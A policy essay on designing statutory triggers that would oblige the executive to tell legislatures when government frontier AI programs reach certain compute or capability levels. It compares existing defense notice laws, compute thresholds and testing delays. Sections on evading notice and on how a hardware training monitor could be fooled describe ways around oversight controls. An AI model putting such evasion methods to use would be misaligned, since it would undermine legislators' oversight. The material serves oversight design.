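# Capability triggers for notifying legislatures about government frontier AI programs

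## What a notice trigger is, and what the law now requires for government AI

A notice trigger is a fact or finding that, under a statute, requires the executive branch to inform the legislature. Lawmakers already use such triggers for military raids and for exceptions to weapons policy. They could do the same for a government's own work on advanced artificial intelligence, requiring the executive to notify named legislators within a set time once a program reached a certain level of capability. The difficulty is in defining that level, choosing how to measure it, and deciding who determines whether a program has reached it.

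Suppose a US Energy Department laboratory trains a new AI model, and its staff find that the model designs and runs AI experiments better than they do. The laboratory's director knows this, and the Secretary of Energy probably soon will too. No federal statute specifically addresses whether Congress must be told in this situation. Officials could brief the relevant committees the next morning, mention the result at a budget hearing a year later, or keep it to themselves.

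### Models, training and state programs

A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The developer sets the weights by training the model. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer passes an enormous amount of text and other data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of data. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as writing a working program, a checking procedure scores each attempt, and the developer adjusts the weights to make success more likely.

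Evaluation means testing what the resulting model can do, including things its developers don't want it to be able to do. Deployment means putting the model to use, and a developer's own staff may use it long before anyone outside does. A company eventually has to sell something, but a government may never release its model, so a rule triggered by public release might never apply.

A state frontier AI program is an effort that a government runs, owns or directs through contractors to build or extend the most capable ("frontier") AI models. The definition is this broad because a government could train a model in a national laboratory, pay a company to train one, or take over what a company has already built. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a route through the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the US executive control the distribution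 of essential supplies and compel firms to accept contracts for national defense. The government could use the act to monopolize the computing power that frontier training needs, which would in effect shut down such training everywhere else without nationalizing any company. Whether the act permits this without the approval of Congress or the courts is contested.

An agency that obtains a frontier model's weights and trains them further on classified data has a program in this sense, while one that only buys access to a commercial chatbot does not.

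### The parts of a notice duty

A notice duty legally requires the executive to inform named legislators within a set time after a trigger. The statute must define the trigger and name a certifier, the person or body whose finding establishes that the trigger has been crossed. It must also set a deadline, identify the recipients and specify what the notice must contain. Two short provisions of US defense law illustrate these elements.

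Section 130f of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Notification requirements for sensitive military operations*, requires the Secretary of Defense to report certain operations to the congressional defense committees (the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers). The statute covers strikes and captures aimed at specific individuals, operations in self-defense or in defense of foreign partners, and missions to free someone from hostile foreign forces.

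Congress enacted the other, newer provision in December 2025 as part of the annual defense policy law, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026. The text, available in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, requires waivers of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, to be reported. That policy normally requires senior officials to approve such a weapon before formal development and again before use. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive these requirements when there is an urgent military need.

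| Part of the duty | Sensitive operations (10 USC 130f) | Autonomous-weapon waivers (10 USC 130g) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An operation of a listed kind | A waiver of the directive |
| Certifier | None named; the Secretary of Defense sends the notice | In practice the Deputy Secretary, whose approval creates the waiver |
| Clock | 48 hours after the operation | 30 days after the waiver |
| Recipient | Congressional defense committees | Congressional defense committees |
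| Content | Notice in writing, with no required items | Rationale, description of the system, expected duration |

Neither provision needs an elaborate certifier, because the department itself sets off both triggers, by ordering a raid or signing a waiver. People may disagree about whether a borderline operation fits the list, but the department will almost certainly know that the operation took place.

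A model can cross a capability trigger, such as becoming better than the researchers who built it, without anyone ordering it. People find out by testing, if they choose to test, and may find out weeks after it happened. The detection lag is the time between when a trigger is actually crossed and when someone obliged to act learns of it. This lag is practically nil for a signed waiver, but for a capability it could easily exceed the 48 hours or 30 days that the statute allows for the notice. A clock that starts only when an official knows would not count any of the lag.

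Another provision of defense law comes closer to a capability trigger. *Notification requirements for cyber weapons*, a section of the U.S. Code, requires notice within 48 hours after the military uses an approved cyber weapon, and a quarterly report on the legal reviews of any cyber capability "intended for use as a weapon". Congress therefore learns of some capabilities before anyone has used them. But whether a capability appears in the quarterly report depends on its intended purpose and a legal review, not on any measurement of how powerful it is. A general-purpose model that turned out to be very good at breaking into computer systems, but that nobody intended as a weapon, would arguably not be covered.

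Congress has usually revised these duties after first enacting them. It enacted section 130f in 2013 and had amended it five times by the end of 2021. Basumallik and colleagues describe similar growth in reporting on the autonomous-weapons directive. The fiscal 2024 act required a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive, the 2025 act added annual reports on approvals and deployments of lethal systems, and the 2026 act extended the reporting to the waivers. Basumallik and colleagues still see a gap, because the department does not have to send an update when a waiver outlasts its expected duration.

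### What binds government AI programs today

None of the AI provisions that Basumallik and colleagues compile from the fiscal 2026 defense act requires an official to tell Congress that a government model has reached a given capability, though two of them cover closely related subjects.

Section 1535 created the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, a group of senior Pentagon officials under the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Its job is to write policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", according to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, commonly means AI that can match people across most or all cognitive work, but the statute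 does not define the term, as Lawfare, a publication on national security law, noted in February 2026. The committee must meet every three months, report to the defense committees by January 31, 2027, and dissolve at the end of that year.

The report is due on a fixed date, regardless of what the department's models can do by then. If, in March 2027, a Pentagon laboratory trained a model like the one in the example, the committee would still exist, but the section would require no further report from it. It is also unclear whether the committee has started work. As of June 30, 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that the department met the April 1 deadline for setting it up. The act does not require the department to announce that it has done so.

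Section 1533 covers how the Pentagon assesses the AI models it uses. A new team must produce a common assessment framework by June 2027, and the department must finish assessing its "major" systems by January 2028. Congress also gets a briefing within 30 days of each of several milestones, but these are milestones in the team's paperwork. A system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year inside the department, and systems used solely for research, development or testing are excluded if they have not gone into operational use. Basumallik and colleagues object that the exclusions may cover the department's own frontier work, where the stakes are highest and monitoring is hardest. The objection is strong, because a newly trained model in a closed laboratory fits the exclusion almost perfectly.

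The intelligence agencies have their own provisions in the same act. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602 ("Artificial intelligence development and usage by intelligence community")* (2025) describes requirements to designate chief AI officers, share reusable systems and track how systems perform, which are matters of internal management. The National Security Act also imposes an older, more general duty to keep the congressional intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities. That duty might cover a model that an intelligence agency built, but it doesn't specify any capability, and it would leave the executive to judge whether training a model was an intelligence activity that the committees should hear about.

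The defense bills for fiscal year 2027 could change this. By mid-October 2026 the House had passed its bill, but the Senate's version had cleared only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The AI provisions that Basumallik and colleagues pick out from the two drafts cover autonomous weapons, procurement, adversaries' AI, the use of AI agents and the reporting of AI incidents within the department.

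The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes section 705 of the bill, which would require recurring reports to the intelligence committees on any novel use of AI before the agencies deploy it. This would give the committees useful advance notice. But the trigger is a planned use, so section 705 would not require a report on a model in a laboratory with no scheduled deployment, however capable it was. No section in the report's section-by-section summary ties notice to capability, though the bill also has a classified annex that outsiders cannot check.

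A separate Senate bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), goes further. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced it in June, and it went to the Armed Services Committee. It would require companies that supply frontier models to the Defense Department to report "materially concerning model behavior" within seven days of discovering it. The term includes a materially increased capability for cyber offense, capabilities related to chemical or biological weapons, and automated research toward more powerful AI. The Secretary of Defense would then have another seven days to notify the Armed Services Committees of both chambers, so Congress could learn of a new capability within two weeks of its discovery.

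The bill's trigger does depend on what a model can do, but it would work poorly for a program that the government runs itself. The bill covers only the Defense Department, so it would not apply to an Energy Department laboratory. Its application to a Pentagon laboratory is less certain. The seven-day clock also starts when the department itself discovers an incident, but concerning behavior counts only if nobody had previously disclosed it to the department. That condition makes sense for a contractor reporting to a customer, but little sense where the department built the model and its own staff saw the behavior first.

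The trigger is also loose, because the bill sets no baseline for judging whether an increase is material and names no test. Contractors would rely on the Secretary's guidance or on what a reasonable person would consider material, and the Secretary would also designate which models count as frontier models. An executive branch that preferred not to send notices would have considerable leeway to avoid sending them.

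### Rules written for companies

Most legislation on frontier AI instead aims to make private developers disclose information to the public or the executive branch. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI likewise required companies training models above a set amount of computation to notify the government and share safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The most developed federal proposal of 2026 follows the same pattern. The July 22 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and submit to outside audits, under rules from a new Under Secretary in the Commerce Department. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, by means such as helping with weapons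 or escaping its developer's control. The definition expressly excludes risk from "lawful activity of the Federal Government".

Even without those words, the bill would miss most government programs. It defines a frontier developer as an entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce, and deploying a model as making it available in commerce to a third party. Its heavier duties fall on developers with gross revenue above $50 million over three years, which a laboratory that sells nothing will not have. A contractor that also trained commercial models would remain a regulated developer, but the bill would not count risks arising from the government's lawful use of the contractor's models. These limits follow from the bill's purpose, which is to regulate commerce. Congress could therefore pass the most ambitious frontier AI bill before it and still have no right to be told about the government's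 own models.

### Existing programs and proposals

No publicly known US program yet amounts to a government race for AGI, though several efforts point in that direction. The most prominent is the Energy Department's Genesis Mission. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) describes it as an effort to boost research and development and to get government, industry and universities to share information. By June 2026 it had drawn over 5,000 proposals and a $1 billion partnership with Japan. By that description, Genesis is a science program that uses AI, but part of it could become a state frontier AI program, depending on what models its laboratories train. Darío Gil, the undersecretary who leads it, wants Congress to write the mission into law, and such a bill would be an obvious place to require notice.

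The federal government has also become more involved with AI companies. The same issue of Axios relayed a report that the administration had held preliminary talks with AI firms, including OpenAI, about giving the government equity stakes. A week later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), by the Center for American Progress, an advocacy group hostile to the administration, argues that officials now control the release of frontier models without explicit authority from Congress. Controlling release is very different from running a program, but the administration's next step bears directly on notice. It reportedly finished a framework for frontier models in August and declined to publish it, and several senators had to write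 a letter asking for information about it.

The proposal for a full state program dates from 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make such a project safer if it happened, without taking a position on whether it would be wise. Her answer includes reporting triggers, under which technical teams would report every quarter, and also whenever the project scaled up its effective compute (computation adjusted for better methods) by a set amount or a model showed a capability on a specified list. She would set the reporting thresholds well below the level at which the project had to stop, so that the warning came in time to act on.

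For urgent cases, she suggests a channel modeled on CRITIC, the system US agencies have used since 1959 to send critical intelligence to the President and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The reports she proposes would go to the project's board, nominated officials in the executive branch, and the project's own audit and risk teams; she does not include Congress among the recipients.

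## What makes a trigger good: objectivity, resistance to manipulation and speed

Hastings-Woodhouse's proposals show why choosing a trigger is hard. An accountant could check a project's computing records to see whether it had scaled up by a set amount, but would learn little about what the resulting model can do. A listed capability, such as breaking into a power grid's controls, is much closer to what a legislator would worry about, but much harder to establish. Four tests help compare such triggers: objectivity, resistance to manipulation, speed and validity.

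### Four tests

A trigger is objective if two competent people with the same records would agree on whether a program has crossed it. Objectivity alone does not make a trigger good. A threshold of 500 laboratory employees would be objective, but headcount is weak evidence of what a laboratory's models can do.

Some important questions fail even this test. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had unusually deep access to internal evidence when it investigated how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes much of that evidence as open to several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained significantly uncertain about how to read it.

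Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company crosses it when overall progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the speedup is plausibly due to AI. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public report that the company seemed to have crossed it already. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted report. Because Anthropic and Cotra relied on different evidence, only part of their disagreement counts against the threshold's objectivity.

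A trigger resists manipulation when it is hard for a program to gain the capability the trigger is meant to detect without setting it off. If a statute required notice of any training run above a given size, a program might stop just short of that size and improve the model by other means. The more money, time and performance the program would lose by doing this, the more resistant the trigger is. A program that stays below the threshold because its model really is weaker has not manipulated the trigger.

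A trigger's speed depends on how long it takes to detect a crossing, certify it and send the notice. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that different quantities first become measurable at different times. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can test a model only once it exists and can observe its effects on the public only after release. The report, which California's governor requested, concerns companies. A government program would follow the same order, though it might never release its models to the public.

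A trigger is valid if it tracks what legislators need to know, which is roughly whether the program has gained a power that calls for a decision from them about money, safeguards or the law. Bommasani and colleagues distinguish the concept that ought to bring scrutiny from the quantity that someone can measure. The two nearly coincide in the US law that limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, because lead is what harms the child. They can differ much more for AI, where the concept might be a model's ability to carry out long research projects unaided and the quantity its score on a set of software tasks.

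*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks models can complete, as extrapolated from benchmark scores, with data from OpenAI and Google on research work inside the two companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam is arguing against forecasts of imminent superintelligence, and the comparison depends on the method of extrapolation, but even a gap a third as large would make the benchmark a poor guide to how a program's models perform on real work.

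A measure can also become a worse proxy for the concept it represents after a law takes effect. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of pretraining compute. Early rules relied on it, but reinforcement learning and the computation a model uses while answering then grew in relative importance. Brundage and colleagues still see a case for imperfect proxies, which are often easier to administer than direct measures of capability and more predictable for those who must comply. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that lawmakers need a way to replace the metric as well as update the value set for it.

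### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long debated a similar choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court or agency decides what a standard requires afterwards. A rule is therefore harder to write than a standard, because someone has to work out the right number in advance, but easier to apply, because the people applying it don't each have to work out what it means.

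A statute might require notice whenever a program trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. An official could apply this rule in minutes, but a program could avoid it by stopping at 9 × 10²⁵. The statute might instead require notice of "a significant advance in a model's ability to cause catastrophic harm". A program couldn't avoid this rule by changing how it trained the model, but two honest officials could argue for weeks over whether an advance was significant.

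Kaplow separates when a law gets its content from how detailed it is, and *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 1997) again treats precision as a separate topic. The distinction matters because the usual complaint about rules, that they cover too much or too little, applies mainly to simple ones. A notice rule could have ten clauses, covering split training runs, further training of borrowed weights and so on. Each clause would make evasion harder but would also give the drafter another chance to make a mistake.

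By Kaplow's reasoning, the effort of writing a rule is worthwhile when people apply it many times, as they do a speed limit. A state program may cross an important capability line only a few times, so effort alone would favor a standard. But an official would decide what the standard requires only after the program has advanced, and that official usually belongs to the branch that owes the notice. Courts decide what many other standards require, but they would seldom see a case about notice, because legislators can hardly sue over a notice they don't know they should have received.

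### The executive as the regulated party

Rules for AI companies are designed for cases where the government wants information and the company may not want to give it. When the executive must notify the legislature, it is in the company's position, but with advantages that no company has. It keeps the records, decides what to classify and often appoints the certifier.

An executive may withhold notice in good faith, because every additional person who knows a secret could leak it and officials may fear alerting a rival government. Notice can also lead to hearings, conditions on funding and perhaps an order to slow down. An executive might instead prefer to send too many notices. If a committee receives one every week, its members may not read the important one, and officials can say later that they told Congress.

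US arms sales show how both a rule and a standard can fail against this kind of party. The Arms Export Control Act requires the executive to notify Congress of sales above certain values, but lets it bypass the usual review in an emergency. In 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared an emergency to approve $8.1 billion of sales to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. The State Department's inspector general later found that the law lets the secretary decide what counts as an emergency, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) reported. The transfers therefore complied with the act, according to Axios' *IG report* (2020).

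The act's numerical thresholds covered less of the arms trade than Congress might have expected. From January 2017 the department also approved 4,221 transfers to Saudi Arabia and the Emirates that fell below them, with an estimated total value of $11.2 billion, according to CNN (2020). These transfers averaged about $2.7 million each, but together they were worth more than the emergency sales. Bloomberg's *Pompeo Overlooked Civilian Risk of Saudi Arms, Watchdog Says* (2020) adds that some of the approvals covered components for precision-guided munitions, on which Congress had placed holds when they were part of sales large enough to require notice. The figures show how much can lawfully pass under a threshold, though they don't prove that officials split up sales to avoid notice, since the arms trade includes many small orders.

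The department also controlled much of what the public could read about the episode. It ordered redactions in the unclassified report, citing executive privilege. CNN saw a full copy and found that the redactions hid references to the amount of the transfers. In *Request for Clarification on Department Redactions*, Lewis (2020) had asked on behalf of the inspector general's office what the department meant by "potential Executive Privilege concerns".

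A government AI program could avoid notice more easily than an arms transfer, which at least leaves a license and an invoice. The program could divide work between two laboratories, describe a new model as an update of an old one, or put off the test that would show that a model had crossed the threshold, so that there is no result to find.

Bommasani and colleagues warn against letting a regulated party decide alone whether a law covers it. They cite an earlier AI policy in New York that produced widespread "null compliance", meaning that outsiders could not tell whether those who disclosed nothing were breaking the law or fell outside it. They favor quantities that outsiders can check. For a secret program, those outsiders would need security clearances.

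Certifiers would also need protection against selective disclosure. Anthropic agreed to METR's assessment but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. A statute could give certifiers the same right when dealing with Congress.

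### What delay costs

Suppose a program takes 30 days to detect that a model has crossed a trigger, another 30 to certify the finding and 14 to transmit the notice. Legislators learn of the crossing 74 days after it happened, and development has continued throughout. If the measured ability doubles every *D* days, it grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*) over a delay of *L* days.

The best-known growth rate comes from METR's work on task time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR (2026) estimates that leading models' time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, they grow about 1.3-fold in 74 days. If progress were twice as fast, with a doubling every 105 days, they would grow about 1.6-fold.

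Measuring the current rate has become difficult. METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the relevant capabilities as getting harder to measure. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* already warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. A drafter would do better to plan for a range of rates than to rely on one.

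| Total delay | Growth if ability doubles every 105 days | Growth if it doubles every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 74 days, as in the example | 1.6-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 62 days, with transmission cut to 2 days | 1.5-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 44 days, with no separate certification | 1.3-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 164 days, with detection taking 120 days | 3.0-fold | 1.7-fold |

Cutting transmission time to 48 hours, the deadline for reporting sensitive military operations, makes little difference. Slow detection is a much bigger problem, because a program could let detection take 120 days without missing any deadline that starts when an official learns that the threshold was crossed.

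The 30 days allowed for detection is realistic only if the program tests often. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a single model, because it has to set up access, find the tools that bring out the model's best performance, repeat failed runs and check for cheating. If a program tested every 30 days and each test took two weeks, the detection lag would average about 29 days and could reach 44. METR has limited staff and skips some models entirely. A well-funded state laboratory could work faster if it chose to.

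Equal growth factors may not represent equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

The scale also measures growth more reliably than it measures absolute levels. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long people take on the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling every 105 days, a factor of 2.3 equals about 126 days of progress, more than the entire delay in the example. A trigger set at an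 exact horizon could therefore fire four months early or late.

Legislators can compensate for a known delay by setting the trigger lower. If the delay is 74 days and ability doubles every 105 days, they would need to set the trigger at about 60% of a given level to hear by the time ability reaches it. Hastings-Woodhouse's advice to set reporting thresholds well below the stopping point follows the same logic.

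### False alarms and misses

Lowering the threshold produces more false alarms, which are notices about models that turn out to lack the capability that matters, while raising it produces more misses, in which a model has the capability but legislators aren't notified. Brundage and colleagues observe that stakeholders differ in which error they would rather tolerate. The choice should depend on how much harm each error would do.

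Let *p* be the probability that a model has the capability, *M* the loss from a miss and *F* the loss from a false alarm. Notifying Congress is worthwhile when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means when *p* is above *F*/(*F* + *M*). Suppose the loss from a miss is 20 units and the loss from an unnecessary notice is 1 unit, counting staff time, a secure briefing and a small risk of a leak. The program should then notify Congress whenever the probability exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%.

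If crossing the trigger instead obliged the program to stop, a false alarm would idle expensive computers and might give a rival several months. If that did 10 units of harm, stopping would make sense only if the probability that the alarm was correct exceeded one in three. These numbers are invented, but an unnecessary halt will almost always do more harm than an unnecessary letter, so many more false alarms are acceptable under a duty to inform than under a duty to stop. Legislators who receive a doubtful notice can also ask questions before acting.

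However, false alarms do more harm as they accumulate. Bommasani and colleagues note that reporting systems in other fields have sometimes used criteria so broad that they risked "drowning signal in noise", and they recommend starting with a narrow set of events and revising it after regular reviews. In their examples, companies and members of the public report harm, often in large numbers. A single government program would send far fewer notices, but only a few legislators and staff would have the clearance to read them, and they might read less closely after repeated false alarms.

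An executive that wanted to hide a finding could exploit this. A statute could make that harder by requiring each notice to state which part of the trigger the model crossed and how confident the certifier is in the finding. Another way to reduce errors, which Brundage and colleagues suggest for company audits, is to let technically knowledgeable regulators grant quick exemptions. For a state program, that power would have to belong to the congressional committees, because an executive that held it could avoid giving notice by exempting itself.

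## Training compute as a trigger

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Lawmakers in Washington, Brussels and Sacramento have each set a compute threshold and attached duties to models above it. A government program can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, so a compute trigger could alert legislators before the model exists. However, training compute now predicts what the finished model can do much less reliably than it used to.

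### How to count the operations

Engineers count in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, where one operation is a single multiplication or addition. For pretraining, they usually estimate the total as

training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters (another name for weights) and *D* is the number of tokens, the fragments of words into which developers cut the training text. To process one token, the model multiplies by each weight and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights on any one token, and in those models only the active parameters count toward *N*.

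Training a model with 1 trillion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

An auditor can check this figure against the hardware. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic typical of training. A cluster of 25,000 such chips running at 40% of peak speed performs 10¹⁹ operations a second, or 8.6 × 10²³ a day, and takes about 116 days to reach 10²⁶. If the two methods produce very different results, one of the records is probably incomplete.

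Compute used in reinforcement learning is harder to count. Each attempt at a task takes about two operations per active parameter for each token the model generates, and the developer then trains the model on only some of the attempts. A statute has to specify whether the compute used for the discarded attempts counts. That question mattered little when the European Union drafted its AI Act, because pretraining then made up 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*.

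Whether a compute threshold counts reinforcement learning as well as pretraining can now determine whether a model triggers notification. If a program spends 6 × 10²⁵ operations on pretraining a model and 5 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. The model crosses a threshold of 10²⁶ if both stages count, but falls well short if only pretraining does.

### The thresholds in law

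Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. It also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, with networking above 100 gigabits a second (Ansari, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Since the order's revocation, federal policy has moved toward testing models directly. EM360Tech (2026) reported that an order of June 2, 2026 told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models and to design a voluntary scheme for early government access.

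California adopted the same number in SB 53, a law on frontier AI developers that took effect in January 2026. The total includes compute used for the original training run and for later fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose), reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

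The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold, 10²⁵, and the most developed notice procedure. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will, so the two weeks can begin before training ends. The law presumes that a model above the threshold has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The company can argue in its notice that its model is an exception, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists.

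The most useful part of this procedure for a state program is its early start. A laboratory that has reserved a cluster for four months knows roughly how many operations it will use, and a statute could require notice at that point. Under the act, no parliament would receive notice of a military program, because the act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

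The FRONTIER Act, the House bill on commercial developers, again uses a threshold of 10²⁶. The July 22 text by the U.S. House of Representatives counts compute from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification" toward the threshold, and it treats a company as a frontier developer as soon as it starts training such a model. The responsible Under Secretary would have to review the threshold at least every two years, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency, but could only raise it. The Under Secretary could not lower the threshold even if a review found that better methods had made it possible to train dangerous models with less compute.

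| Instrument | Threshold | What counts | Who can change it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Training; later stages not spelled out | Secretary of Commerce | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Cumulative training compute | European Commission | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Original run and later training | State legislature | In force |
| FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ | Original run and later training | Under Secretary, upward only | Bill, text of July 2026 |

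Much of the pressure has been to raise these thresholds, because every company above them has to pay for compliance. Ansari notes that one group of researchers has recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶. A notice statute for a government program doesn't need to protect small businesses from that cost, and an unnecessary notice does little harm, so its drafter can set a much lower threshold.

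### What compute does well

Compute is the most objective of the candidate triggers and the quickest to detect. Once the statute defines what to include, the logs should give the total almost exactly. The detection lag can be negative because the program plans a run before starting it. Legislators could learn of a 10²⁶-operation run on the cluster of 25,000 chips 116 days before it finished.

A compute trigger also doesn't require anyone to guess in advance which capability to test for. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) prefers compute thresholds for this reason, since tests for known dangers will miss unknown ones. The paper designs a way to halt training worldwide, which is far more drastic than notifying a legislature, but the argument applies equally well to notification. The *Issue Brief* on measuring compute from the Frontier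 Model Forum, the industry's own association, takes a more limited view. It treats compute as a useful proxy until better measures mature, and as one of several possible triggers for testing a model directly.

A government that owns its cluster already holds most of the evidence needed to estimate how much compute a training run used. Ansari lists what commercial computing providers record for billing and maintenance: the type of chip, the hours each customer used, the network layout and the power drawn. He rates monitoring based on such records as deployable today. A national laboratory would keep similar records to allocate time on its machines.

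However, each provider sees only the compute used on its own machines, so nobody automatically adds up the total for a program that uses a national laboratory, a contractor's data center and a commercial cloud. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that compute has no accounting standard and that even divisions of one large company sometimes measure it differently. A statute would have to set a standard or order an agency to write one.

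The executive would also be reporting on itself. Ansari found that the EU and US rules relied on figures the developers supplied, with no independent technical check. Software can use a cluster's power and network data to distinguish AI training from other work, with 95% accuracy in one set of tests, but he found no systematic study of operators who disguised their training.

Kimpson has since tried something close to this (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, 2026). He recorded the electric current flowing into an AI chip for 23.4 hours while it trained models, ran finished ones or sat idle. He fitted a statistical model to the current during permitted work (running finished models and idling) and had it flag anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When hidden training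 alternated with permitted work, it caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

This could let a certifier check a program's logs without trusting its software, but the method has limits for a government laboratory. It detects whether a chip is training but does not count operations. The permitted work did not include weather or weapons simulations, which fill much of a national laboratory's schedule. The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 25,000 separately monitored chips would produce thousands of false alarms an hour, so an inspector would have to sample chips or combine their signals. Most seriously, if the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is recording what permitted work looks like, the monitor can learn to accept training and raise no alarm, so the inspector would need to control that first recording.

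### Capable models below the threshold

The case against compute as a trigger became much stronger on December 4, 2026, when Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. The disclosure appears in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which is mainly about using pretraining loss to pace AI development. It is based on Anthropic's own records, whereas outsiders previously had to estimate these figures.

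Counting more of the training would not have brought these models over the thresholds in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A government program that matched one of these models could therefore stay below the thresholds without hiding anything or splitting up a training run.

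The disclosure leaves open how Anthropic's strongest models compare with the threshold. "Most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the Fable and Mythos models are probably exceptions. He guesses that training Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that newer methods could produce an equally good model with about a third as many. If he is right, a 10²⁶ trigger would have caught Fable 5.0, but a program could now train an equivalent model using almost exactly the threshold amount of compute. These are an outsider's estimates, and Nesov had to lower his earlier figure for another Claude family after the disclosure.

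Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs could miss fairly capable models if used alone, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said the threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside regulation. He still regards compute as an important basis for AI research, but wants regulators to also consider models' actual capabilities and how fast AI is accelerating research. He believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he acknowledges that he can't see their data. If he is right, a program with less skilled engineers would need more compute for the same result, so a compute trigger would work better on that program than on Anthropic.

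#### Efficiency

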